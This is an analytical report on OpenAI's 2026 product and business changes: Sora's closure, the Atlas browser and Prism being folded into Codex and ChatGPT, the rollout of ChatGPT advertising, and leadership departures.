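Accounts differ on how much warning Disney had. Reuters reports that teams from both companies were working on a Sora project on the evening of Monday 23 March, and that the Disney team learned of the closure 30 minutes after the meeting ended. "It was a big rug-pull," a source said. In a podcast interview summarised in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman said he had told Disney's outgoing and new chief executives, Bob Iger and Josh D'Amaro, about the decision before it became public. He said D'Amaro's first words were "I get it." Both accounts could be true if the chief executives heard first and didn't tell their staff.

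Disney lost a source of fan videos and also a business version of Sora that OpenAI had begun testing. Disney had expected to use it that spring for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects. OpenAI therefore dropped a possible enterprise product, weeks from release, to focus on other enterprise products. Altman said the companies were still looking for ways to work together, but Jin and Toonkel described the relationship at the end of March as effectively dormant. In August Disney turned to TikTok for short videos, opening its film and television library to creators there, whose clips would also appear in Disney's own vertical video feed, according to 超聚焦 (2026), in *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了*, a column on a Chinese technology site.

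### The reasons people gave

The main reason OpenAI's leaders gave was a shortage of computing power. "It's always about compute," Altman said in the podcast interview. He compared the decision to OpenAI's earlier one to close several projects that were going well, including robotics, to concentrate on GPT-3. He now expected the next generation of models, and the agents they would power, to matter as much. A spokeswoman likewise told the Journal that OpenAI was directing its computing power to wherever it produced the most "long-term economic value".

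OpenAI needed chips both to run the Sora app and to train new video models. It was about to train one for ChatGPT but cancelled it after working out the cost, according to Jin and Toonkel. It was also weeks from finishing a new general model, code-named Spud, and needed chips to run the coding and business products that would use it.

OpenAI's researchers could see on an internal dashboard how many chips each group had. Some were surprised by Sora's share, since video earned little and did nothing to improve the language models. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI did not have enough computing power even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that deciding how to divide it was becoming more painful.

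Brockman's technical argument explains why OpenAI cut video in particular. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models. An improvement to GPT can help with code, speech and text at once, while an improvement to Sora mostly helps only Sora. OpenAI kept image generation, also a creative consumer tool, and Brockman said it could do so because the image tool uses the GPT design. That decision suggests leaders were not simply turning away from entertainment.

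Copyright is a weaker explanation. Sora launched with loose controls, and the Motion Picture Association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston all objected. The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. complained about clips of him, which OpenAI then blocked. The company Cameo also won a court case over the name of the face-scanning feature, as iAfrica notes. Some employees worried that the app was unsafe, or that a feed of low-quality videos would damage OpenAI's reputation. These problems must have made Sora less attractive to keep. But OpenAI had tightened its copyright controls, and the Disney agreement was a large step towards settling matters with Hollywood. No executive or anonymous source quoted in the accounts of the decision names copyright as the cause.

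Reporters also cited the IPO as a reason for the decision, though Altman and Brockman did not mention a listing in their explanations. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argued that expensive, unprofitable products were bound to be cut first before a listing, and Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI was tightening spending because of the IPO.

### Peebles and the team

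Altman told staff that the Sora team would move to longer-term work such as robotics. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Peebles, the team's head, announced his departure on Friday 17 April, nine days before the app closed. He credited Sora with prompting "a huge amount of investment in video across the industry". Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, continued with video after OpenAI stopped.

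Peebles then returned to video, founding a startup with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg to train video models and sell them to filmmakers, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*. In October The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to this startup, which would make it a professional tool. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of the report, the two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model's weights, the learned numbers it would need to run Sora itself. If the deal goes through, someone other than OpenAI will supply the chips. That would fit Altman's explanation well, since OpenAI would be willing to let Sora survive as long as it did not have to run it.

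### Do the numbers support the commercial explanation?

Sora is unusual among OpenAI's cuts because outsiders have estimates of both its costs and its revenue. Users had spent roughly $2.1 million on in-app purchases by the time it closed, according to ContentGrip. That would cover about two days of losses at the reported rate. Sora's total revenue was higher, because the figure leaves out API payments from developers and any ChatGPT subscriptions bought mainly for video. But it would have to be more than a hundred times higher to offset the reported losses. A month after launch, Peebles publicly described the economics as "currently completely unsustainable", in a post that Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* dates to 30 October.

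Sora's losses were small relative to OpenAI's finances, so they do not show that OpenAI closed it to save cash. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, about 2.6% of the $14 billion that OpenAI was projecting to lose in 2026, according to The Next Web, and an even smaller share of the cash shortfall it expected by the end of the year. Disney's $1 billion would have covered losses at that rate for more than two and a half years, nearly the whole length of the agreement. OpenAI also closed a $122 billion funding round that spring. The size of the loss is also evidence against the IPO as a direct cause, because removing it would barely change the accounts that investors eventually see.

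The chips Sora used are a better explanation for its closure. At Mathivanan's rental price, a million dollars a day buys about 500,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 21,000 chips running day and night. This rough estimate leaves out the training run that OpenAI cancelled. Chips were harder to get than money, and Anthropic was winning business customers in the meantime. Of the commercial pressures on OpenAI, competition with Anthropic therefore fits Sora's closure best.

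OpenAI has not published what the chips that had run Sora earned when they ran Codex, a figure it would need to show that closing Sora was the right commercial decision. After closing Sora to the public, it kept paying for the robotics research, the part of the work furthest from making money. That choice is hard to explain by near-term revenue, since Brockman himself described robotics as still partly "in the research phase".

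## The Atlas browser and OpenAI for Science

OpenAI closed Sora, but it absorbed the Atlas web browser and OpenAI for Science, a group that made AI tools for researchers. Work on a closed project stops, while an absorbed project loses its separate name, budget or leader but passes some of its code, staff or research to other teams. Companies tend to announce this as "folding" a project into existing teams, which can mean anything from a real transfer to a slow closure.

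### What Atlas was for

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac on 21 October 2025. The browser had ChatGPT built in, and in "agent mode" the chatbot could move between pages by itself to carry out a task for the user. An optional "memories" feature personalised its help. OpenAI said it would not train its models on people's browsing unless they opted in, and would not use business users' data at all, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).

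Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* compared the commercial idea behind Atlas with that of Chrome, which Google built to capture, improve and make money from its search engine. OpenAI built Atlas to do the same for ChatGPT. But getting people to change browsers is hard. Arc, an earlier challenger to Chrome, barely passed a million App Store downloads, and ChatGPT's users already had a website, a phone app and a desktop app. The agent mode might have persuaded them to switch, but it was unreliable. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) describes the site's earlier tests, in which tasks tended to stop after a few minutes.

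### The plan for one desktop application

When Simo's warning about side quests became public in March 2026, EMARKETER's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools* named Atlas as a project OpenAI might scale back. A few days later, the Journal reported a plan to merge Atlas with ChatGPT and Codex in one desktop "superapp". "We realised we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks," Simo wrote in a memo quoted by The Keyword. According to Telecom Live's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas are becoming one ‘superapp’*, she wrote that the fragmentation was "slowing us down" and making it harder to reach the quality OpenAI wanted. The phone app would stay as it was. Anthropic already offered its chatbot, coding agent and office agent in one desktop app.

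Accounts differ on who led the overhaul. The Decoder wrote that Brockman was temporarily leading it while Simo handled distribution. The Keyword called Simo the leader and Brockman her support, but also quoted the Journal as saying that he would "oversee the product revamp". Brockman was most likely responsible for building the application and Simo for getting people to use it. Whatever the original split, Brockman took over Simo's product work when she went on medical leave in early April.

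OpenAI built the combined application by adding to Codex. In April it gave the Codex desktop app an image generator, more than 90 plugins (connections to other companies' software) and the ability to operate other programs on a Mac. Codex also gained a browser built on the Atlas project, according to Particle News. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told VentureBeat that OpenAI was developing the application in public and "evolving it out of the Codex app". When the reporter asked why these features were going into Codex rather than the better-known ChatGPT, he replied that Codex was OpenAI's most powerful agent and already worked on people's computers. "We will make it make sense at some point," he added.

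In May Brockman took permanent charge of product strategy. He put ChatGPT, Codex and the developer API in one organisation and told staff that OpenAI would "invest in a single agentic platform", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. Sottiaux became head of the central product team. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* adds that the company wanted to simplify its product range before a possible IPO. The memo to staff, which the article quotes, gives a different aim, "to win across both consumer and enterprise".

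The new application came out on 9 July, together with ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a task such as preparing a budget or a slide deck. OpenAI announced the end of Atlas the same day, near the bottom of *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Atlas would stop working a month later, on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. The table draws on that post, OpenAI's closure notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and reports from The Next Web (*OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026) and the technology site tbreak.

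| Part of Atlas | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Agent that carries out tasks on websites | Moved to ChatGPT and Codex, with a second browser on OpenAI's servers for remote tasks |
| Ordinary browsing | Moved to a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, with tabs, downloads, a password manager and autofill |
| Help from ChatGPT while reading a page | Available in Chrome, through OpenAI's extension |
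| Bookmarks, history and open tabs | Not carried over automatically; users had to save their own |
| Planned Windows version | Cancelled; Windows users got the ChatGPT app |

Most of the technology therefore survived, and James Sun of OpenAI credited Atlas users, who "took a leap of faith on a new browser", with teaching the company how to build its successor. But OpenAI stopped trying to replace Chrome, and its closure notice explains how to import Atlas bookmarks into Chrome, where ChatGPT now runs in a sidebar. OpenAI gave up the part of Atlas that competed most directly with Google and kept the agent, which it needed to compete with Anthropic. That fits the change of rival from Google in Altman's December memo to Anthropic in Simo's March meeting.

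Cost probably mattered too, though OpenAI published no figures. After April it was developing two browsers, one in Atlas and one in Codex, and each browser needs constant security work, according to the closure notice. But moving the agent did not remove the main danger. Researchers tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details, according to The Next Web, and the browser inside ChatGPT can also log into accounts.

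### How ChatGPT and Codex became one product

In the July release, the Codex desktop app in effect absorbed the ChatGPT app and took its name. People who had the Codex app updated it as usual, and it became the ChatGPT app. People who had the old ChatGPT app had to download the new one, and OpenAI renamed the old one ChatGPT Classic.

Summaries of what OpenAI's leaders wanted in 2026 differ between "focus on ChatGPT" and "focus on coding", but by the summer these goals partly overlapped. ChatGPT Work uses Codex's technology, so improving the way Codex handled long tasks also improved ChatGPT Work. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI to roll Codex, ChatGPT and Atlas into desktop superapp within weeks*, described the merger as a push into the enterprise market, with Codex becoming a productivity tool for people who don't program. OpenAI said that more than a million of the five million people using Codex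 each week in July used it for work outside software.

The overlap was only partial, because plenty of work on ChatGPT has nothing to do with coding. A better coding agent does little for someone asking for a recipe on a phone. The products were not yet fully merged even on the desktop. According to the help page *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, Codex remained a separate view with its own history, and users could not select it on the web or in the phone app. OpenAI also promised to keep updating ChatGPT Classic, so the simplification temporarily left it with an extra program to maintain.

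*ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints about the new app from Mac developers and writers. Steve Troughton-Smith mocked OpenAI for replacing an app written specifically for the Mac with one built on Electron, a framework for running web software on the desktop. Federico Viticci wrote that the rollout was going badly and that the division between ordinary chats, work agents and coding was confusing. These complaints were awkward for OpenAI because Simo had justified the merger partly on quality.

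OpenAI kept combining the products through the autumn. In late August, Sottiaux said that ChatGPT and Codex would eventually become one product, with the same underlying technology and a single entry point (新智元, *OpenAI高管：ChatGPT与Codex合体，终局是个人AGI*, 2026). In October, OpenAI said it would retire custom GPTs, the specialised versions of ChatGPT that users could build, and move their functions to plugins that work in both ChatGPT and Codex (THE Journal, *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture*, 2026). After the company's developer conference, Sottiaux also promised to merge the Chat and Work modes and to build in Dots, OpenAI's new always-on personal agents (董, *“重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”*). By December, OpenAI had shipped the single application that Simo described in March, but it had not finished merging the products as Sottiaux had described.

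By mid-October, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). That is about one for every 30 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, up from one for every 450 when Simo set out to turn casual users into heavy ones. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the later count includes people who never write code and may give the agent only a small task each week. But the purpose of the merger was to attract those people. Revenue also shifted toward business customers, as OpenAI wanted. In June, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, put their share at roughly 40%, and by November Brockman said they supplied most of the company's revenue.

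### OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil joined OpenAI in June 2024 as chief product officer. His duties overlapped with Simo's after she arrived in 2025, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), and that autumn he moved to research to start OpenAI for Science. Tech and Business' *OpenAI executive departs as company restructures scientific research division* dates the group's launch to September 2025.

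Its best-known product was Prism, which OpenAI launched on 27 January 2026. Prism was a free online workspace where scientists could write papers together with help from GPT-5.2, then a recent OpenAI model. It used LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians and physicists write most of their papers. Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account could have unlimited projects and collaborators (*Introducing Prism*, 2026).

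OpenAI broke up the group less than three months later. On Friday 17 April, the day Peebles announced that he was leaving, Weil posted that it was his last day too, because OpenAI for Science "is being decentralized into other research teams". OpenAI confirmed to WIRED that it was winding Prism down and moving the roughly ten people behind it under Sottiaux, who would try to build Prism's functions into the Codex desktop app (WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*). 智东西 reports that the whole science group had ten people. WIRED's account is more likely to be correct, since it confirmed the changes with OpenAI and the group's researchers were moving to other teams.

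OpenAI said that splitting up the group would put scientific work closer to the teams building its models, products and infrastructure, according to Particle News. Saving money is unlikely to have been the reason, since the group's ten people were only about 0.2% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* connects the decision to the same super-app plan that absorbed Atlas. That explanation fits Prism better than it fits the research.

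In the parts of his farewell that WIRED quotes, Weil did not criticise the decision and called his time at OpenAI "mind-expanding". But Peebles warned in his own farewell, as 智东西 relays it, that it is easy to get trapped working only on what matters most, and that a research lab has to keep exploring different directions to last. 智东西 also cites a report in The Information that some employees thought Simo's arrival had shifted power from research teams to product teams. Prism's move to Codex fits that complaint, though the rest of OpenAI for Science fits it less well because that work went to other research teams.

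The research continued, with far more impressive results than OpenAI for Science had time to produce. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI system produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a longstanding question about the equations for moving fluids. On 26 October the company announced three more discoveries, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are. It also asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI worked with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research to analyse data from millions of mouse brain cells, which thousands of AI agents did in 32 minutes. The agents suggested biological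 mechanisms for scientists to test.

These successes partly support OpenAI's reason for dispersing the group. A model that is good at reasoning in general can also prove theorems, so the people who improve such models may not need a science division. But OpenAI did not attribute the discoveries to Weil's former staff, and they might have happened whether or not the group survived. Helping ordinary scientists is a separate job, and OpenAI still does some of it. It started a science blog on 15 November, and the next day it announced on its *Science* page that 200,000 researchers would get free access to its best models. That offer, too, is hard to explain if OpenAI was simply trying to cut costs.

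Prism lasted longer than the April announcement implied. OpenAI scheduled its closure for 1 January 2027, after which it will delete users' data, and published a guide to moving to Codex, according to 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026). The staff moved to Codex, but researchers have to export their own projects. In November, after the group had ended, Prism's launch page still carried a link labelled "OpenAI for Science".

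In October, Weil's new company, Warp Sciences, raised $215 million at a valuation of $865 million to build an automated American laboratory for drug chemistry work that companies now send to China, according to Stanciuc's *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (2026). The investment shows that OpenAI lost a leader who could raise a lot of money for scientific work. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to give up Prism, because a chemistry laboratory is a very different business from software for writing papers.

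### What to ask about a "folded" team

To tell whether OpenAI has transferred a project or is slowly closing it, it helps to know who now owns the work, how many people do it, and who can stop a decision. Atlas and Prism have a clear owner in Sottiaux, who took over the Prism team in April and has run the combined products under Brockman since May. OpenAI divided the scientific research among several teams, so no single executive is accountable if it shrinks.

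Headcount is harder to establish. About ten people moved with Prism, but that figure is useful mainly if someone can compare it with the number six months later, because a manager can reassign ten people inside a large product group without announcing it. OpenAI's closure notice for Atlas explains what will happen to bookmarks and cookies but doesn't mention the browser's staff.

A reorganisation can easily take away someone's power to stop a decision, because that power often comes with their post. As head of OpenAI for Science, Weil could argue for Prism as his own product. A former Prism engineer who wants more time for LaTeX now has to persuade Sottiaux, whose main job is to make ChatGPT and Codex succeed. If the engineer fails, a writing tool lacks a feature. Losing such an argument is much more serious for a team whose job includes objecting to the release of a dangerous model, as the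 Preparedness team's did before OpenAI reportedly split its work at the end of July.

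## Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman delayed advertising in December 2025 so that staff could work on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI showed its first ads ten weeks later. It expanded advertising to dozens of countries while closing Sora and absorbing Atlas and Prism. By early December 2026, the ads were earning an annualised $2 billion to $3 billion.

### From a delay to 89 countries

Simo ended the delay on 16 January 2026 with the OpenAI post *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). She wrote that OpenAI would start testing ads in the United States within weeks, for free users and subscribers to ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month plan that launched there the same day. The marketing site Search Engine Journal noted that she was careful to present ads as a way to support access, not as a source of revenue.

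OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. Anthropic had just run Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, and Altman replied on X that Anthropic was "dishonest" and sold an expensive product to "rich people", according to AIChief. Lightcap asked for "a few months" to get the ads right.

OpenAI continued its advertising work in March, contrary to Editor J's claim that it stopped again. On 26 March, ten days after the press reported Simo's warning about side quests, the company added an update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), calling early results "encouraging" and announcing pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May OpenAI released a test version of Ads Manager, a tool that lets businesses buy ads themselves, so it had not shelved its advertising tools either. The claim may be partly right, because OpenAI's leaders may have given advertising little attention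 even without pausing it. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes advertising as seeming at times like "an afterthought" in 2026, while OpenAI competed with Anthropic for developers.

Most of the expansion came after July. The table combines OpenAI's announcements with two later counts from Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

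| Date in 2026 | Where OpenAI sold ads |
|---|---|
| 9 February | United States |
| 26 March | Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced |
| 11 August | United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea added |
| 31 August | more than 40 countries |
| 24 September | 63 countries |
| 22 October | 89 countries |

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the latest total as 83 countries, but adding 26 to the previous 63 makes 89. It also reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000.

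### Who sees the ads, and how OpenAI chooses them

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. The more expensive plans have no ads. OpenAI excludes anyone who says they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. A free user can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, while a Go subscriber has to move to a more expensive plan to avoid them. When OpenAI began testing ads, it kept them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

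Ads appear below ChatGPT's answers and are labeled as sponsored. Someone looking for recipes might see one for a meal kit. In October OpenAI explained how its system picks the ad. The system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar numbers. Separately, a language model that OpenAI has further trained for this task reads the conversation and suggests candidate ads. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the model interprets intent over several messages, and an auction decides which ad to show. For example, if a parent asks about Lisbon and then about flying with a toddler, a language model can infer that a family hotel would be relevant even though the parent never typed those words.

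The auction gives money a larger role than OpenAI described in February, when it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* now refers to "expected relevance and outcomes". In a typical click auction, the system multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. A $2 bid with a 3% chance is worth 6 cents and beats a $4 bid with a 1% chance, which is worth 4 cents. OpenAI's wording fits this design, in which advertisers bid for the ad slot and not for a place in ChatGPT's answer.

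### How advertisers pay

At first OpenAI sold ads directly to a small group of companies. The Next Web (2026) reported in early March that these buyers got little data on how their ads performed, which favoured large corporations that could afford to experiment. In May OpenAI introduced per-click bidding, in which advertisers pay only when someone clicks their ad. It also let businesses buy ads through advertising agencies such as WPP and Omnicom.

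By the end of August, most campaigns used either click bidding or bidding aimed at an outcome such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). When advertisers bid for sales, OpenAI has to know when a sale happens. An advertiser can report purchases to OpenAI through a pixel, a small piece of tracking code on its website, or directly from its own servers.

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads performed poorly. OpenAI responded with the example of an online retailer that had earned three times what it spent over 28 days, though it probably chose one of its best cases. OpenAI also cut prices, hired staff from Meta and, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, signed deals with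 two advertising technology firms. The price cuts and unused space suggest that OpenAI had more ad space than advertisers wanted to buy.

### What the ads earn

OpenAI announced on 31 August that annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion. In early December Friar said it had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the better guide to typical revenue, because Cyber Monday is one of the year's busiest days for online shopping.

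Advertising revenue doubled between August and November while the number of advertisers grew about fivefold, so annualised revenue per advertiser fell from about $50,000 to about $20,000. A fall would be expected when small businesses join and prices drop.

Actual advertising revenue in 2026 will be much less than $3 billion. If it grew steadily between the published figures and stays at the Cyber Monday rate through December, it will total about $900 million. That would be less than 3% of the roughly $35 billion in revenue OpenAI has projected for the whole year. Advertising was growing fast, but it was too small to prevent the autumn plateau in OpenAI's overall revenue.

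The sums look even smaller when divided among the people who use ChatGPT for free or on the low-cost Go plan. At the February launch, these people made up more than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users, according to Neowin. If that share holds for 1.2 billion users, $2 billion a year is about 15 cents a month for each of them, and $3 billion is about 23 cents. Not all of them see ads, so the average for those who do is higher. By comparison, a Go subscription costs $8 a month.

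OpenAI's main posts on advertising don't give the cost of a free user, so it is unclear whether 15 cents is enough. OpenAI does say that the Free and Go plans need "significant infrastructure", and eWeek's *OpenAI to Test Ads in ChatGPT Free and Go Tiers* reports OpenAI's view that subscriptions alone cannot support the demand. Advertising at $3 billion a year would offset less than 7% of the $45 billion cash shortfall expected for 2026, before subtracting the cost of selling and running the ads. However, that shortfall also covers training and business customers.

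OpenAI's shortage of cash explains its move into advertising better than the other commercial pressures on the company do. The ad test began four months before OpenAI announced its draft S-1, so the listing is a weaker explanation, and ads in a free chatbot do little to win business customers from Anthropic. Advertising may also have survived the push to focus, when Sora did not, because it needs few chips. OpenAI places each ad below an answer it has already paid to produce, and choosing the ad probably takes far less computing power than making a video.

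### Could advertising change the answers?

Critics of advertising in chatbots have two main worries. The first is that a company may train its chatbot to keep people talking, because each extra conversation gives it another place to sell an ad. The second is that the answers will start to favour advertisers. Alex Yip of AppsFlyer, a firm that measures advertising, told AdExchanger that users may see little appeal in a paid placement once the model has already found the "best options and prices". He was advising advertisers to offer discounts, but his point also suggests that OpenAI has an incentive to give slightly less complete answers, which would make the ads below them more useful.

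In her January post, Simo wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promised that OpenAI would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. She also promised that ads would not influence answers, and that OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Altman added on X that the company would not accept money to influence what ChatGPT tells people.

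There is fairly good evidence that ads and answers are separate in ChatGPT's software. The system that selects ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, so a failure in the first does not delay the second. An outside technical analysis, reported in April by AI Beat (2026), found that ads reach the browser in the same data stream as the answer but as separate, structured objects. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT is writing paid mentions into its text. It doesn't rule out a slower influence through training, since OpenAI could reward a model for answers that lead to more clicks without connecting the two systems.

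The evidence on users' trust comes from OpenAI itself. In March it reported that the ads had no effect on its trust measures and that few people dismissed them, and in August it said the measures "remained strong", but it gave no numbers either time. Researchers outside the company have begun to study the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. To test for bias in the answers, a researcher could put the same shopping questions to many accounts with and without ads and count how often advertisers' products come up. This test would miss any change that OpenAI made to the model for all users. The promise about time spent is harder to check from outside because it concerns what OpenAI's engineers try to maximise. Charging advertisers by the click or sale somewhat weakens the incentive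 to keep people chatting, since OpenAI then earns nothing from ads that produce neither, however long the chat lasts.

OpenAI has kept to the wording of its privacy promise, which covers data going from OpenAI to advertisers, but it has widened the range of data its ad system uses. In January Simo described ads that matched the current conversation. When the test began in February, the system also used past chats and earlier reactions to ads, although users can switch this personalisation off. OpenAI also promised in February to prevent narrow targeting, but by August it was offering "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means groups built from an advertiser's own customer lists. Such lists and the tracking pixel send data from advertisers to OpenAI, so they fall outside the privacy promise.

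OpenAI has also loosened some of its early limits on where ads appear. During the test, it showed no ads immediately after ChatGPT made an image, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide by the technology consultancy Gend. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a larger visual format and illustrated it with ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI had presented the earlier limit as part of a test, so it broke no promise. But its commitment to put trust ahead of revenue had no time limit, and that commitment became harder to reconcile with its instructions to staff in December, when Brockman made revenue their main measure.

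## The change of commercial leadership in July and August 2026

Simo, who introduced the ads and told staff to drop side quests, ran most of OpenAI's business until April 2026. By mid-August she had given up her full-time job, and OpenAI had announced that its former operating chief and its head of sales were leaving. Brockman took over most of what they had run.

### Who ran the business before

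OpenAI created the post of CEO of Applications for Simo in 2025, when she was already on its board. The job covered both products and business operations. Lightcap, Friar and Weil began reporting to her, while Altman concentrated on research, computing power and safety, according to a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting (Сизов, 2026). Fortune (2026) estimates that two-thirds of the organisation reported up to her. She had taken the grocery-delivery company Instacart through its IPO in 2023, and many people expected her to gain more responsibility once OpenAI was listed.

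Lightcap joined OpenAI in 2018. He was chief financial officer until 2022 and then chief operating officer, and he set up the first versions of its finance, legal and sales teams, according to Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. Denise Dresser, previously chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, joined in December 2025 as chief revenue officer, in charge of sales. The Stack, a technology news site, describes her task as helping a "nerdy frontier lab" learn to sell to businesses.

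Some accounts of the August departures wrongly call Dresser the finance chief. Friar became chief financial officer in June 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and still held the post in December 2026. The mistake may come from confusion with Lightcap, a former finance chief who announced his exit in the same week as Dresser. A finance chief answers for the accounts in an S-1, so losing one two months after submitting the draft would have been a much worse sign for the IPO than losing a head of sales.

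### The April reshuffle

In early April Simo told staff that she was taking "several weeks" of medical leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic illness she had discussed publicly. According to her memo, which Axios reviewed, Brockman would run the product organisation, while Friar, Dresser and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, would divide business and operations among them. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down at the same time to recover from cancer.

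Lightcap moved from operations to "special projects", reporting directly to Altman. One project was a possible joint venture with private-equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more profitable and later sell them. The venture would distribute OpenAI's technology and was reportedly valued at $10 billion before outside investment. A private-equity firm can introduce an AI supplier to every company it owns, and Axios notes that some of those companies may become large customers. Lightcap's new job therefore still partly involved sales, although he no longer ran a large department.

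Four months after joining, Dresser had taken on most of Lightcap's old duties as chief operating officer and was covering part of Simo's job, in addition to her own.

### Three exits in five weeks

Simo announced on 9 July that she was giving up her full-time role, and she stayed on as a part-time adviser. During three months of leave, she had learned that her recovery would be slower and more complicated than she had expected, according to *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA. She wrote that in seven years of illness she had repeatedly ignored advice to slow down.

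OpenAI had no plans to hire a successor to Simo, according to CNBC's reporting in PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), although Сизов wrote that her decision forced Altman to look for one. The company divided her duties among Brockman, Friar and Kwon. Brockman remained in charge of products and took over the revenue organisation, which put him in charge of Dresser's department.

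Lightcap announced his departure on 11 August. He said he wanted to "start something new" and work on problems that might stand in the way of artificial general intelligence, but did not say which problems he meant.

Two days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that Dresser would leave after a transition period and that Dali Rajic, the president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz, would replace her. Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had "made the difficult decision to leave" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*, 2026). But The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that Brockman phoned her in August to tell her that her time at the company was ending. The Information's account fits the announcement better, since OpenAI already had a successor when it announced her departure.

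Sales were growing fast when Dresser left. Brockman told staff that annualised revenue had risen more than 20% in July and that enterprise revenue had risen 32%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席营收官丹尼斯离职，系本周第二位出走核心高管* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. At those rates, an enterprise share of 46% would rise to about 51% in one month. Friar had forecast in January that the share would be nearly 50% by the end of the year, and Dresser said in April that the company was on schedule, according to 财联社's *OpenAI首席营收官突然离职 本周第二位核心高管出走* (2026). The enterprise share had passed 50% by August.

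These figures make it hard to argue that Dresser had failed, but they don't show that she was responsible for the growth. Customers who wanted the cheaper GPT-5.6 might have bought it whoever ran the sales team.

### What Rajic was hired to do

Rajic had spent more than a decade selling software to large companies. In 2012 he joined AppDynamics, which sold tools for monitoring software, and helped pitch it to investors for an IPO. Cisco bought it for $3.7 billion the day before the planned listing in 2017. He then worked at the security company Zscaler and moved in 2024 to Wiz, which Google bought for $32 billion. According to *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (Forlini, 2026), Josh Kushner, an investor in the company, introduced him to OpenAI, and Brockman decided to hire him.

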